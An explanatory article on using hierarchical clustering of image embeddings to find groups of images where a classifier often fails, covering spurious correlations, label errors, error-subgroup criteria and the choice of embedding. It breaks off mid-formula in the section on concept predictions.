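# Hierarchical clustering of image embeddings to find groups where a classifier often fails

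## Background: average accuracy, hidden failures and image embeddings

Hierarchical clustering of image embeddings is a technique for finding the kinds of image that a classifier often gets wrong. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as smiling and not smiling. The technique represents each image as a list of numbers (its embedding), groups similar images into a tree of progressively smaller clusters, and picks out the clusters where the classifier makes many mistakes. Developers need such a technique because a classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail on one kind of image, and the overall accuracy alone doesn't show this.

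To build a classifier, developers collect labelled images, which are images with the correct class recorded. They adjust the network's internal settings until its answers match the labels on one part of the collection, the training images. They then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on separate test images, because a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its accuracy in whichever group it handled worst was 99.9% on the training images but 41.1% on the test images. Its overall test accuracy was 94.8%.

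### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a classifier gets 92% of 10,000 test images right, but only 40% of the 200 that share a trait it has trouble with.

| | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 with the trait | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,120 | 93.1% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |

The overall figure is a weighted mean. If a group makes up a share p of the test images, then

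overall accuracy = p × (accuracy in the group) + (1 − p) × (accuracy elsewhere).

Here p is 0.02, so a gap of 53 points between the group and the rest lowers overall accuracy by about one point. A developer who sees 92% instead of 93% has no reason to look for a failing group. Yet those 200 images, 2% of the set, account for 120 of the 800 mistakes.

CelebA is close to this invented case. Its test set has 19,962 faces, and *ExMap* (2024) counts only 180 blond men among them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 95.7% overall and 40.3% for blond men, the worst group, for a network trained in the ordinary way. If the network had misclassified every blond man, its overall accuracy would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

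An error subgroup is a set of similar images on which a classifier is much less accurate than on the whole test set. Papers also call it a "slice", "error slice" or "blind spot". *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin-lesion classifiers, which do worse on melanoma, the dangerous class, and on darker skin.

### Why such groups arise

Some of the clearest cases come from medical imaging, because a radiologist can sort the images by hand. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for several X-ray collections and traced poor accuracy to rare cases, faint visual signs, wrong labels and spurious correlations.

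Their hip-fracture network found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of the less common breaks across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the fractures that were hard to see. Rare groups are not always harder to detect. In a collection of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases but were the easiest to detect, presumably because metal shows up clearly on an X-ray.

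Degenerative joint disease was far more common in the same collection, but the network performed poorly on it. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. The signs of the disease are subtle, and a radiologist's check found that only 60% of the images with the disease were labeled "abnormal". Such labeling errors train the network to give wrong answers and, if they also occur among the test images, cause some of its right answers to be counted as mistakes.

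A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in most of the training images but does not define the class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found one in a network for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference and matched the published result for that kind of network.

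Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study the effect under controlled conditions. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

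Garg and colleagues give a formula for how a network performs when it relies on the background. Suppose the background agrees with the bird in 95% of images, and the network answers according to the background 98% of the time. Out of 10,000 images, it gets 2% of the 9,500 ordinary ones wrong (190 mistakes) and 98% of the 500 exceptions wrong (490 mistakes). So 72% of the mistakes come from 5% of the images, while overall accuracy is still 93.2%. The example is extreme, since this network gets only 2% of the exceptions right, while the real one got 60% right on its worst group. But the real network's mistakes are concentrated in the same way, and a search for groups with many failures depends on that concentration.

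Networks tend to rely on such cues because simple features are easier to fit than the shape of a bird or the texture of a lung. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect examples from the literature in which networks used a copyright tag to identify horses, snow to identify wolves, and a hospital's own markers to identify pneumonia. They also explain that a normal test does not catch the problem because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and carry the same correlation. Accuracy therefore stays high until somebody uses the network on images from elsewhere.

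Models trained on much broader data still had this problem in mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 124 types of spurious correlation. The best model scored 37.1%. The questions were developed from mistakes by one such model, GPT-4o, so the score does not show how often these models fail in normal use. It also predates the current generation of models.

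### What a list of attributes misses

The usual way to find failures hidden by an average is to list attributes, such as age, sex or lighting, have people annotate every test image with them, and compute accuracy separately for each value. This works well if the right attribute is on the list, but it takes a lot of labour. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* that ImageNet-X, an annotated version of the validation images of the large ImageNet collection, records sixteen attributes per image. Failures may also depend on several attributes at once, and the number of groups to check then grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Sixteen attributes with two values each give 65,536 combinations, more than the 50,000 validation images.

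A more serious problem is that someone has to think of the attribute first. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) examined a network that detected smiles in CelebA with 92% accuracy. Clustering found a group of photographs that the network often misclassified, in which some object or artifact appeared above the person's head. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network's answer were brightest there, away from the mouth. Inferring a cause from a few heatmaps takes some interpretation, but someone listing attributes beforehand would probably not have included objects above the head.

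*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using a network that looked for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The images had 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. Splitting the images by those attributes exposed no group with very low accuracy. Splitting them into 15 groups by an automatic method repeatedly exposed groups with accuracy under 60%, while most groups were near 90%. The groups did not correspond to age, sex or ethnicity. The method was a statistical mixture model, with no tree, and it used the network's own predictions as well as visual similarity to form the groups. The researchers also tuned how much weight the predictions got. This helps the method find large gaps in accuracy, so the result can't be credited to visual similarity alone, although the low-accuracy groups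 were real.

Neither approach can find a group that is absent from the test images. Metzen and colleagues stress this limitation because a classifier is most likely to fail on the rarest cases, which are also the most likely to be missing, so they generate artificial images of them.

### From an image to an embedding

Grouping images by similarity requires a way to measure similarity, and comparing raw pixels works poorly. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and two photographs of the same elephant in different poses can differ in almost all of them.

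A neural network processes those numbers in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one before, and the last layer produces one score per class; the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layer just before the last is the penultimate layer, and its output is the usual embedding. In symbols, for an image x the network first computes the embedding h(x) and then the scores

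scores = W h(x) + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, all fixed during training. Krishnakumar and colleagues used a ResNet50, a common network with fifty layers, whose embedding has 2,048 numbers.

The last step is only a set of weighted sums, so whatever distinguishes one class from another must already be present in the embedding. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that the embedding of an ordinarily trained network contains both the feature that defines the class (here, the bird) and the spurious one (the background), and that much of the failure comes from how the last layer weights them. Retraining that layer alone can raise accuracy on the rare groups considerably. This helps with finding failures, because a waterbird in a forest can receive the wrong class and still have an embedding that differs from a landbird's.

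Euclidean distance is the standard way to compare two embeddings. It is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to more than three dimensions: subtract the lists number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each,

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²].

With three numbers, the distance between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 5, 6) is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5. The formula is the same for 2,048 numbers, with more terms in the sum. Distances are useful for telling whether one image lies nearer to a second than to a third, and a distance of 5 means little without others to compare it to.

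### Clustering, and the method in four steps

A clustering algorithm sorts images into clusters, which are groups of images whose embeddings lie close together. It needs no annotations, but it doesn't name the clusters, so a person has to look at the images in each one and work out what they share.

K-means, the simplest common clustering algorithm, requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it with k from 2 to 5 and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. It worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist had earlier found the same split by reading through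 the network's mistakes. It did not work for the bone X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

Even imperfect clusters can indicate a classifier's performance on its worst subclass better than the overall score does. In the experiments in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), the network's worst-cluster performance was on average less than half as far from its performance on the worst true subclass as its overall performance was.

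If a developer forms many clusters and reports the one with the lowest accuracy, part of that low accuracy may be due to chance. The developer can guard against this by checking the clusters' accuracy on held-out images, which are labelled images that were not used to build or choose the clusters. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, fitted their groups on one set of X-rays and measured accuracy on another.

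Hierarchical clustering differs from k-means in producing a whole tree of nested clusters, so the user can decide how finely to divide the images after seeing how they group. UDIS, the method of Krishnakumar and colleagues, uses such a tree to look for failures. In outline:

1. Embed. Run every test image through the classifier and keep the output of the penultimate layer.
2. Build a tree. Start with each image as a cluster of its own and keep merging two similar clusters until a single one holds everything.
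3. Cut the tree. Choose from it a set of clusters that do not overlap.
4. Rank the clusters by accuracy, lowest first, and look at the images in those at the top of the list.

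## What counts as an error subgroup, and which images to cluster

Ranking clusters by accuracy always produces a worst cluster, even when the classifier's mistakes are unrelated. That cluster counts as an error subgroup only if its accuracy is well below the overall accuracy, it contains enough images to matter, and its errors share a cause (coherence). Coherence is the hardest requirement to meet. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that a random sample of misclassified images has a high error rate but may not fit any single description.

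### How much worse, and how many images

Most methods turn "well below" into a threshold. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give, a group qualifies if

error rate in the group − error rate overall > τ,

where τ is a margin the user sets. UDIS uses a ratio instead and keeps clusters whose accuracy is below two-thirds of the overall accuracy. These rules can disagree. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, examined a network that misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purses. Among purses that scored low on a feature that seems to respond to buckles, it misclassified 41.8%. With a margin of ten points, the purses without a visible buckle are an error subgroup. Under the two-thirds rule, applied to purses alone, they are not, because their accuracy is 58.2% and the cut-off is 46.1%. Yet 64%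 of all the mistakes on purses are in that group.

Minimum sizes also differ. UDIS accepts clusters of five images. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) searched 5,000 ImageNet test images for groups of at least 25 with an accuracy of at most 40%, using a network that was 69% accurate overall. They found 25 such groups, which together contained 954 images and had an accuracy of 34.9%. These groups held 19% of the images and about 40% of the network's mistakes. A minimum size also gives some protection against groups whose low accuracy is due to chance, which a later section discusses.

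Zhang and colleagues object to the threshold itself. Each image is either in the group or out of it, so a few images that don't belong, or an ordinary fluctuation in the error rate, can push a group over the line. In a group of 20, two images move the error rate by ten points. Their alternative, which they built for object detectors (networks that locate objects in an image), starts from a hypothesis in words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model judges whether each object fits, and its raw scores z for the answers "yes" and "no" give a degree of fit between 0 and 1:

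c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)].

They keep the objects with c above 0.5, sort them by c, and fit a straight line of error against c in a sliding window. If the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, they accept the hypothesis. The idea is that if occlusion causes errors, clearer cases should produce more of them. "Very distant cars" failed this test because its errors showed no consistent trend.

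On their benchmark, the trend test beat error-rate thresholds by a small margin, an average of 3.7% in F1, which combines the share of accepted hypotheses that are right with the share of right hypotheses that the method accepts. Taking the steepest of many slopes, from windows of as few as five objects, also lets in some trends that are due to chance, although a variant based on rank correlation did about as well (0.78 against 0.77) and held up under a correction for testing many hypotheses. The bigger obstacle here is that a cluster doesn't come with a hypothesis in words. Distance from the cluster's centre might substitute for c, but the methods that follow all use hard membership.

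### "Wrong for the same reason"

Wang and colleagues require the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training images helped or harmed the network's answers on them. They estimate this with influence embeddings, which the next section explains. One of their ImageNet groups unexpectedly mixes vine snakes with analog clocks. The training images that most harmed the network's answers on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

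That group would probably fail the definition Plumb and colleagues use, which requires the images to share a concept that a person can understand. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people shown the same group formed different hypotheses about it, and that a description could match most of the images in a group even if the classifier did not do badly on the full set of images fitting that description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends collecting every image that fits the description and measuring accuracy on all of them.

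Another candidate for "same reason" is the same wrong answer. CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, scores a group partly by

1 − H / log L,

where L is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 1 if every image in the group received the same wrong class and 0 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over all classes. It is easy to compute, but Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, show how it can mislead. Their method, HUDD, examined a network that sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. Looking straight ahead was not one of the eight, and the network classified such images as top centre in some cases and top left in others, so one cause produced two wrong answers. It also answered "top centre" for eyes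 whose gaze was close to the border with top right, which is a different cause. With only two classes the score says almost nothing, since every misclassified smiling face gets the same wrong answer.

Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as something whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. *HiBug2* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the researchers repaired a network's errors on white, sitting teddy bears, and accuracy also rose on error subgroups that shared only the colour or only the pose. By this definition, those groups had at least part of their cause in common, although more training on teddy bears might also help for unrelated reasons. This definition is probably the closest to what a developer wants to know, but applying it means retraining the network for each candidate group.

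So in practice, clustering methods use similarity between images as a proxy for a shared cause of error. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that there was no proper measure of coherence that worked without extra labels, and they propose one. They link each image to its k nearest neighbours, count the links that stay inside the group, and divide by the group's size. On CelebA, this number always rose from a broad group to a narrower one, for example from all blond people to blond men, as a measure of coherence should. Variance, the usual measure of spread, should have fallen but sometimes didn't. But the new measure uses no information about errors, so a high score shows that the images are alike, and the classifier may still be wrong about them for different reasons.

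### All images, or only the mistakes?

The choice of which images' embeddings to cluster determines what the clusters can reveal. For example, a classifier tested on 3,100 street photographs, 100 taken at night and 3,000 during the day, might get 60 wrong in each set, giving it an overall accuracy of 96.1%.

If the developer clusters only the 120 mistakes, and the clustering works, the result is one cluster of 60 night images and one of 60 day images. Both have an accuracy of 0% because they contain only mistakes. If the developer clusters all 3,100 images, the night cluster has an accuracy of 40% and the day cluster 98%. Only the second result shows that the classifier is unreliable at night. Plumb and colleagues describe how looking only at mistakes can mislead. A classifier might be right on 90% of images of zebras with people, but a method that returned only the 10% it got wrong would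 make it look as if the classifier always failed on such images.

Clustering all the images has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a group of mistakes in a large, mostly correct cluster. Suppose 40 of the 60 daytime mistakes come from 50 photographs taken against a low sun, and the clustering, which groups images by overall similarity, puts those 50 in a cluster of 500 pictures of wide roads. With three other mistakes in the cluster, its accuracy is 91.4%. UDIS would discard it because that is above the 64.1% cut-off, and the low-sun problem would go unnoticed. If only the 120 mistakes were clustered, those 40 images would be a third of them and much easier to find.

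This is why HUDD clusters only mistakes. The simulator that supplied the eye images rarely turned the head far enough to hide one eye, so such images hardly affected the network's measured accuracy, but a safety engineer needs to know about this case. Clustering only mistakes causes a problem when Fahmy and colleagues use the clusters to pick new images for retraining. Since every cluster is an error cluster, every new image is assigned to one, including images the network handles correctly. They respond by capping how many images each cluster may take, in proportion to its number of errors. In the street example, the caps for night and day would be equal, even though the classifier is thirty times as likely to get a new night image wrong.

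CB-SLICE also clusters only misclassified images, so Konforti and colleagues can't rank the groups by accuracy. They rank them by agreement on the wrong class and by compactness, with a penalty for very small groups.

When a classifier makes a single decision, such as smiling or not smiling, UDIS clusters all test images. For photographs that can contain several objects, Krishnakumar and colleagues take one category at a time and cluster only the images in which the network predicts it. They found a cluster of images with screens in which the network wrongly predicted cups, and another in which it used teddy bears as evidence of a bed. All the errors in these clusters are false positives. Images with cups that the network missed are excluded, so finding them requires a second clustering of the images labelled as containing a cup. Singla and colleagues therefore analyse images grouped by prediction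 and images grouped by label.

The UDIS cut-off also gives odd results in this setting. It compares a cluster's accuracy with the network's accuracy on cups over the whole test set, which will be high because most photographs contain no cup and the network correctly reports none. If that overall accuracy is 96% but only 60% of the reported cups are real, the cut-off is 64%, and even a cluster of average quality falls below it.

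*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for object detectors. It first clusters the false alarms and missed objects. For each cluster, it then computes the average distance from an error to its nearest neighbour in the cluster, and adds every correct detection that is closer than that average to one of the errors. The enlarged group has a meaningful precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports).

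In the street example, the rule might add 25 of the 40 correct night images and 1,850 of the 2,940 correct day images. The error rates would then be 71% and 3%, not far from the true 60% and 2%. The exact values depend on how tightly the errors are packed, because a tight cluster includes fewer correct neighbours. They are therefore better for ranking groups than for stating how reliable a detector is.

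### Error rate and share of errors

The night and day groups each contain half of all the mistakes. Singla and colleagues separate a group's error rate (the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong) from what they call error coverage, its share of all the errors in the test set. The two are related by

share of errors = share of images × (error rate in the group / error rate overall).

The night images' share of errors is 3.2% × (60% / 3.9%), or about 50%. A user deciding when to trust the classifier needs the error rate. A developer can use the share of errors to work out how much overall accuracy would rise if every error in a group were fixed, which here is 1.9 points for either group. UDIS ranks by accuracy alone, so it places a cluster of five misclassified images above the whole night group. Singla and colleagues rank by the product of error rate and share of errors. Plumb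 and colleagues multiply the error rate by the number of errors, which gives the same order.

| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Day | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Five of the day images, all wrong | 5 | 5 | 100% | 4.2% | 0.04 |

The product seems the better default for deciding what to look at first. Computing it requires the correctly classified images as well as the mistakes, because the error rate depends on both.

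### Wrong labels and hard images

A group of test images with the same labelling mistake can meet all three requirements. Wang and colleagues found a likely case among news articles. Their network had an accuracy of 3% on a group of 139 articles, because it classified nearly all of them as business when they were labelled science and technology. Many of the articles were about technology companies, so the labels may well have been wrong.

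Wrong labels are common in image collections, and more common among a classifier's apparent mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the thousand classes. Using the new annotations, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculated that 28% of the images one ResNet-50 appeared to get wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. A developer who clusters only the mistakes therefore has two and a half times the usual rate of wrong labels. The problem gets worse with stronger classifiers. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining ImageNet mistakes of a few top models and judged that nearly half were not mistakes.

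It makes sense to measure an error subgroup's accuracy against correct labels, and to treat a cluster of bad test labels as a finding about the dataset. Bad training labels, however, cause real errors. One of the ImageNet groups that Wang and colleagues found consists mostly of sidewinders that the network classified as horned vipers. Volkov and colleagues show a validation image of a sidewinder mislabelled "horned viper"; to a non-expert the two snakes look nearly identical. The same confusion in the training labels could explain the group, but this is a guess, because Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation images.

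Some images may simply be hard. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, ran eleven very different networks on ImageNet and found that 11.5% of the validation images were misclassified by at least ten of them. Shown pairs of images, people could tell 81% of the time which one the networks would find easier. The researchers thought label errors had only a minor influence on this result, but the newer annotations suggest a larger one. Guo selected the images that four models all got wrong, a similar share of the collection (10.8%), and 41% of them had wrong labels.

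Some images that are hard for classifiers are also hard for people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that people and networks both did worse on images that annotators took a long time over or disagreed about. But the overlap is partial. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of the rotated objects, while networks made errors such as mistaking a stretcher for a matchstick. When people saw the images for only 40 milliseconds, they failed on unusual poses too.

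A group of images that the classifier often gets wrong counts as an error subgroup even if people find those images hard too. A gaze detector that fails when the pupil is barely visible is unsafe in that situation, whether or not a person could do better. How well people do can still help in choosing a remedy. If they can recognise an overturned stretcher, the information is in the image and more training may help, but a different sensor may be the only remedy when the pupil is hidden.

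## Which representation of the images to cluster

Clustering groups images whose embeddings are close, so the choice of embedding determines which mistakes can end up in the same cluster. For example, two misclassified faces may both be blurred while only one has a hat. They are close together in an embedding that records blur but far apart in one that records only headwear, and no clustering algorithm can recover the blur from the second embedding. UDIS takes its embedding from the classifier under test. Other methods use the relevance of individual neurons, the influence of training images, a separate network, or predicted concepts.

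### The classifier's penultimate layer

For their smile detector, Krishnakumar and colleagues clustered embeddings made up of 2,048 numbers. Each number is the average of a feature map, a small grid showing how strongly one pattern occurs at each position in the photograph. Averaging removes most of the information about where a pattern occurs. For photographs of several objects, they used a different network, a DenseNet, which gives 1,920 numbers.

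The penultimate layer is attractive mainly because any difference between clusters can affect the classifier's scores, which are computed from this embedding alone. But if a waterbird in a forest gets almost the same embedding as a landbird, it joins a cluster of correctly classified landbirds, and that cluster's accuracy stays high. The most complete confusions are therefore the hardest to find this way. The method depends on the embedding preserving some difference between the misclassified images and the images they resemble, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues' work suggests it often does.

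Training can also remove attributes that don't help to separate the classes, even if they would explain a failure. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023). They compared 99 ways of clustering the mistakes of six networks, most of them for cars. They added causes of failure such as blur, darkness or a face mask to some of the images, so that they could check the clusters against known causes. Some of the embeddings came from general-purpose networks, which they used either unchanged or after further training on the task with images that didn't have the added faults. The further training made the clusters match the known causes less well. They think it erased general features that had helped to group the faults. A classifier's own penultimate layer comes from similar training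 and may have the same weakness, although they didn't test it.

### Maps of neuron relevance

HUDD, the method of Fahmy and colleagues, describes a misclassified image by how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For neuron i in one layer and the neurons l in the layer above,

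Rᵢ = Σₗ [zᵢₗ / Σₖ zₖₗ] × Rₗ, with zᵢₗ = aᵢ × wᵢₗ⁺.

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation (its output for this image) and wᵢₗ⁺ is the weight of the connection, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 has two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 1, the other with activation 1 and weight 4. They contribute 2 and 4, so they receive relevance 2 and 4.

Stopping at a chosen layer gives a table of relevance scores for that layer. In AlexNet, an early image network, one convolutional layer gives a table of 169 positions by 256 feature maps, or 43,264 numbers. HUDD rescales each entry H to

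(H − min) / (max − min),

where the minimum and maximum are over all the misclassified images' maps for that layer. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their tables, entry by entry.

Every image in a layer gets the same rescaling, so all distances change by the same factor and the layer's cluster tree stays the same. The rescaling matters because HUDD builds a tree for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. The comparison between layers is still rough, because a distance summed over 43,264 entries tends to be larger than one summed over the 4,096 entries of a later AlexNet layer, which may favour the smaller layer.

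Relevance maps can separate images that received the same wrong answer for different reasons. They work less well when the cause affects the whole image. Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is why clusters based on such maps did poorly on noise, blur, darkness and changes of scale. Two equally blurred faces may produce quite different maps if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes. Because the maps are compared entry by entry, the distance between them can also be large when the same object is on the left of one image and the right of the other, at least in layers that keep positions.

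### Influence embeddings

Wang and colleagues describe a test image by the training images that shaped the network's answer. They start from an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a test image z (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) would change if someone removed the training image z′ and retrained the network:

I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The gradient g(z) lists how much the loss on z changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change.

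The influences of all the training images on z would make a natural description of z, but that list is as long as the training set. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate H⁻¹ by M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where λ is a diagonal table and M has few columns, usually 100. The influence embedding is

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g(z).

It has 100 numbers, and it has the dot-product property: multiplying the embeddings of a training image and a test image entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives the approximate influence of one on the other,

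I(z′, z) ≈ μ(z′) · μ(z).

Clustering by distance makes sense because every training image has a similar influence on two test images whose embeddings are close together. The influences of a training image z′ on test images z₁ and z₂ differ by μ(z′) · (μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)), which can't exceed the length of μ(z′) times the distance between the two test embeddings.

The formula is easier to interpret for the last layer alone. Leaving out the Hessian, the similarity of two test images is

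g(z₁) · g(z₂) = [(y₁ − p₁) · (y₂ − p₂)] × [h₁ · h₂].

In the first factor, p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so y − p is the prediction error. The second factor is the similarity of the two images' penultimate-layer embeddings. The table compares three faces with a smiling face that the network gave only a 10% chance of smiling. The error for that smiling face is (0.9, −0.9).

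| Other face | Predicted chance of smiling | Its error | Product of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 20% | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.44 |
| Smiling | 99% | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.018 |
| Not smiling | 80% | (−0.8, 0.8) | −1.44 |

Two faces with similar penultimate-layer activations thus end up apart if the network is wrong about them in opposite directions. Images that the network classifies correctly and confidently have errors near zero, so their embeddings all lie near zero and tend to cluster together whatever the images show.

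Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that images with similar labels and predictions group together without any extra setting to tune. But the embedding includes the true label, so mistakes separate from correct answers partly because of how the embedding is built. In the earlier street example, the misclassified night photographs would tend to separate from the correct ones, giving the same misleading result as clustering only the mistakes. A developer also can't assign a new photograph to a cluster without first labelling it.

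The method needs the network's weights and at least a sample of its training images. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of 8.9 million weights in the network's last layers, so their embeddings could use information from more than the penultimate layer. They grouped these embeddings with k-means. A later section covers InfEmbed-Rule, their tree-like variant.

### An outside encoder

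An outside encoder is a separate network, trained for another purpose, that computes the embeddings. Attaoui and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, which gives 512 numbers per image. Another common choice is CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) extends this approach to medical images. It turns the data stored with each scan into short texts, encodes them, and combines the resulting embeddings with the image embedding, so that clusters can reflect information absent from the pixels.

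An outside encoder's embeddings don't depend on the classifier, so they may group images that the classifier treats very differently. Encoders also differ in which images they rate as similar. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examined pairs of images that either CLIP or DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, rated as very similar but the other did not. CLIP grouped images by the type of object or by text in the picture, while DINO responded more to colour and less to orientation. Images misclassified because of a colour cast might therefore form a cluster under DINO but be scattered under CLIP.

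Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, give a systematic way to find groups of images that one encoder clusters and another doesn't. They compute a table of similarities between all the images under each encoder, subtract one table from the other, and use the eigenvectors of the result to identify the groups.

A further problem is that the main object tends to dominate an embedding. Clusters of dog photographs may simply be breeds, with the dim or blurred pictures spread over all of them. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, try to correct this by subtracting the average embedding of each class:

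r(x) = e(x) − average of e over images of x's class.

Subtracting the class average from an image's embedding assumes that the embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings. The class average is then the object part plus the average surroundings part, so the subtraction leaves only the difference between this image's surroundings and the average for its class.

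In the Waterbirds training images, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, this would make the exceptions stand out. If v is the difference between the land part and the water part, the results are:

| Image | What remains after subtraction |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.95 v |
| Landbird on land | 0.05 v |
| Waterbird on water | −0.05 v |
| Landbird on water | −0.95 v |

The two common groups almost overlap, and the two rare ones move far out on opposite sides. But any condition shared by every image of a class is also lost. If every photograph of one type of tank shows snow, the subtraction removes the snow along with the tank.

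Alblas and colleagues tested the step on photographs of 93 dog breeds. The subtraction lowered the silhouette score of the breeds (how well images of the same breed grouped together, on a scale from −1 to 1) from 0.64 to −0.13. Some drop is unavoidable, since the subtraction moves the breeds' averages to nearly the same point. The new clusters are better evidence of its effect, since they included puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows. The classifier was 90% accurate overall and 71% accurate on a cluster of 14 cluttered or blurry pictures, but that is only four mistakes, so the gap could be due to chance. The clustering also left 53% of the images unassigned.

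In another test, the researchers distorted every dog picture in one of five ways. CLIP's embeddings, unlike relevance maps, captured effects that cover the whole image, but the method found three clusters instead of five. One combined artificial snow and rain, and another combined motion blur and a blacked-out strip.

The method was much less useful on 289 images of military vehicles cut from three videos. The clusters largely grouped images by video, which the developer could have done from the file names. Frames from one video share the same surroundings, so a class average can't cancel them out. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting each video's average instead.

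### Concept predictions

CB-SLICE, a method by Konforti and colleagues, works with a concept bottleneck model. This kind of network first predicts whether named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", are present, and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. On Waterbirds, the concepts were 112 annotated bird features, plus the background.

For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE converts the predicted probability c of each concept into its logit, log[c / (1 − c)]. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 become larger. CB-SLICE then clusters the images' lists of logits with a mixture model that also encourages images in a group to share the same true and predicted concepts. The logits could equally well be used to build a cluster tree.

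Most concepts have little to do with a given mistake, so CB-SLICE first selects those that matter. For each concept it computes

T = (1 − c) × D(absent) + c × D(present),

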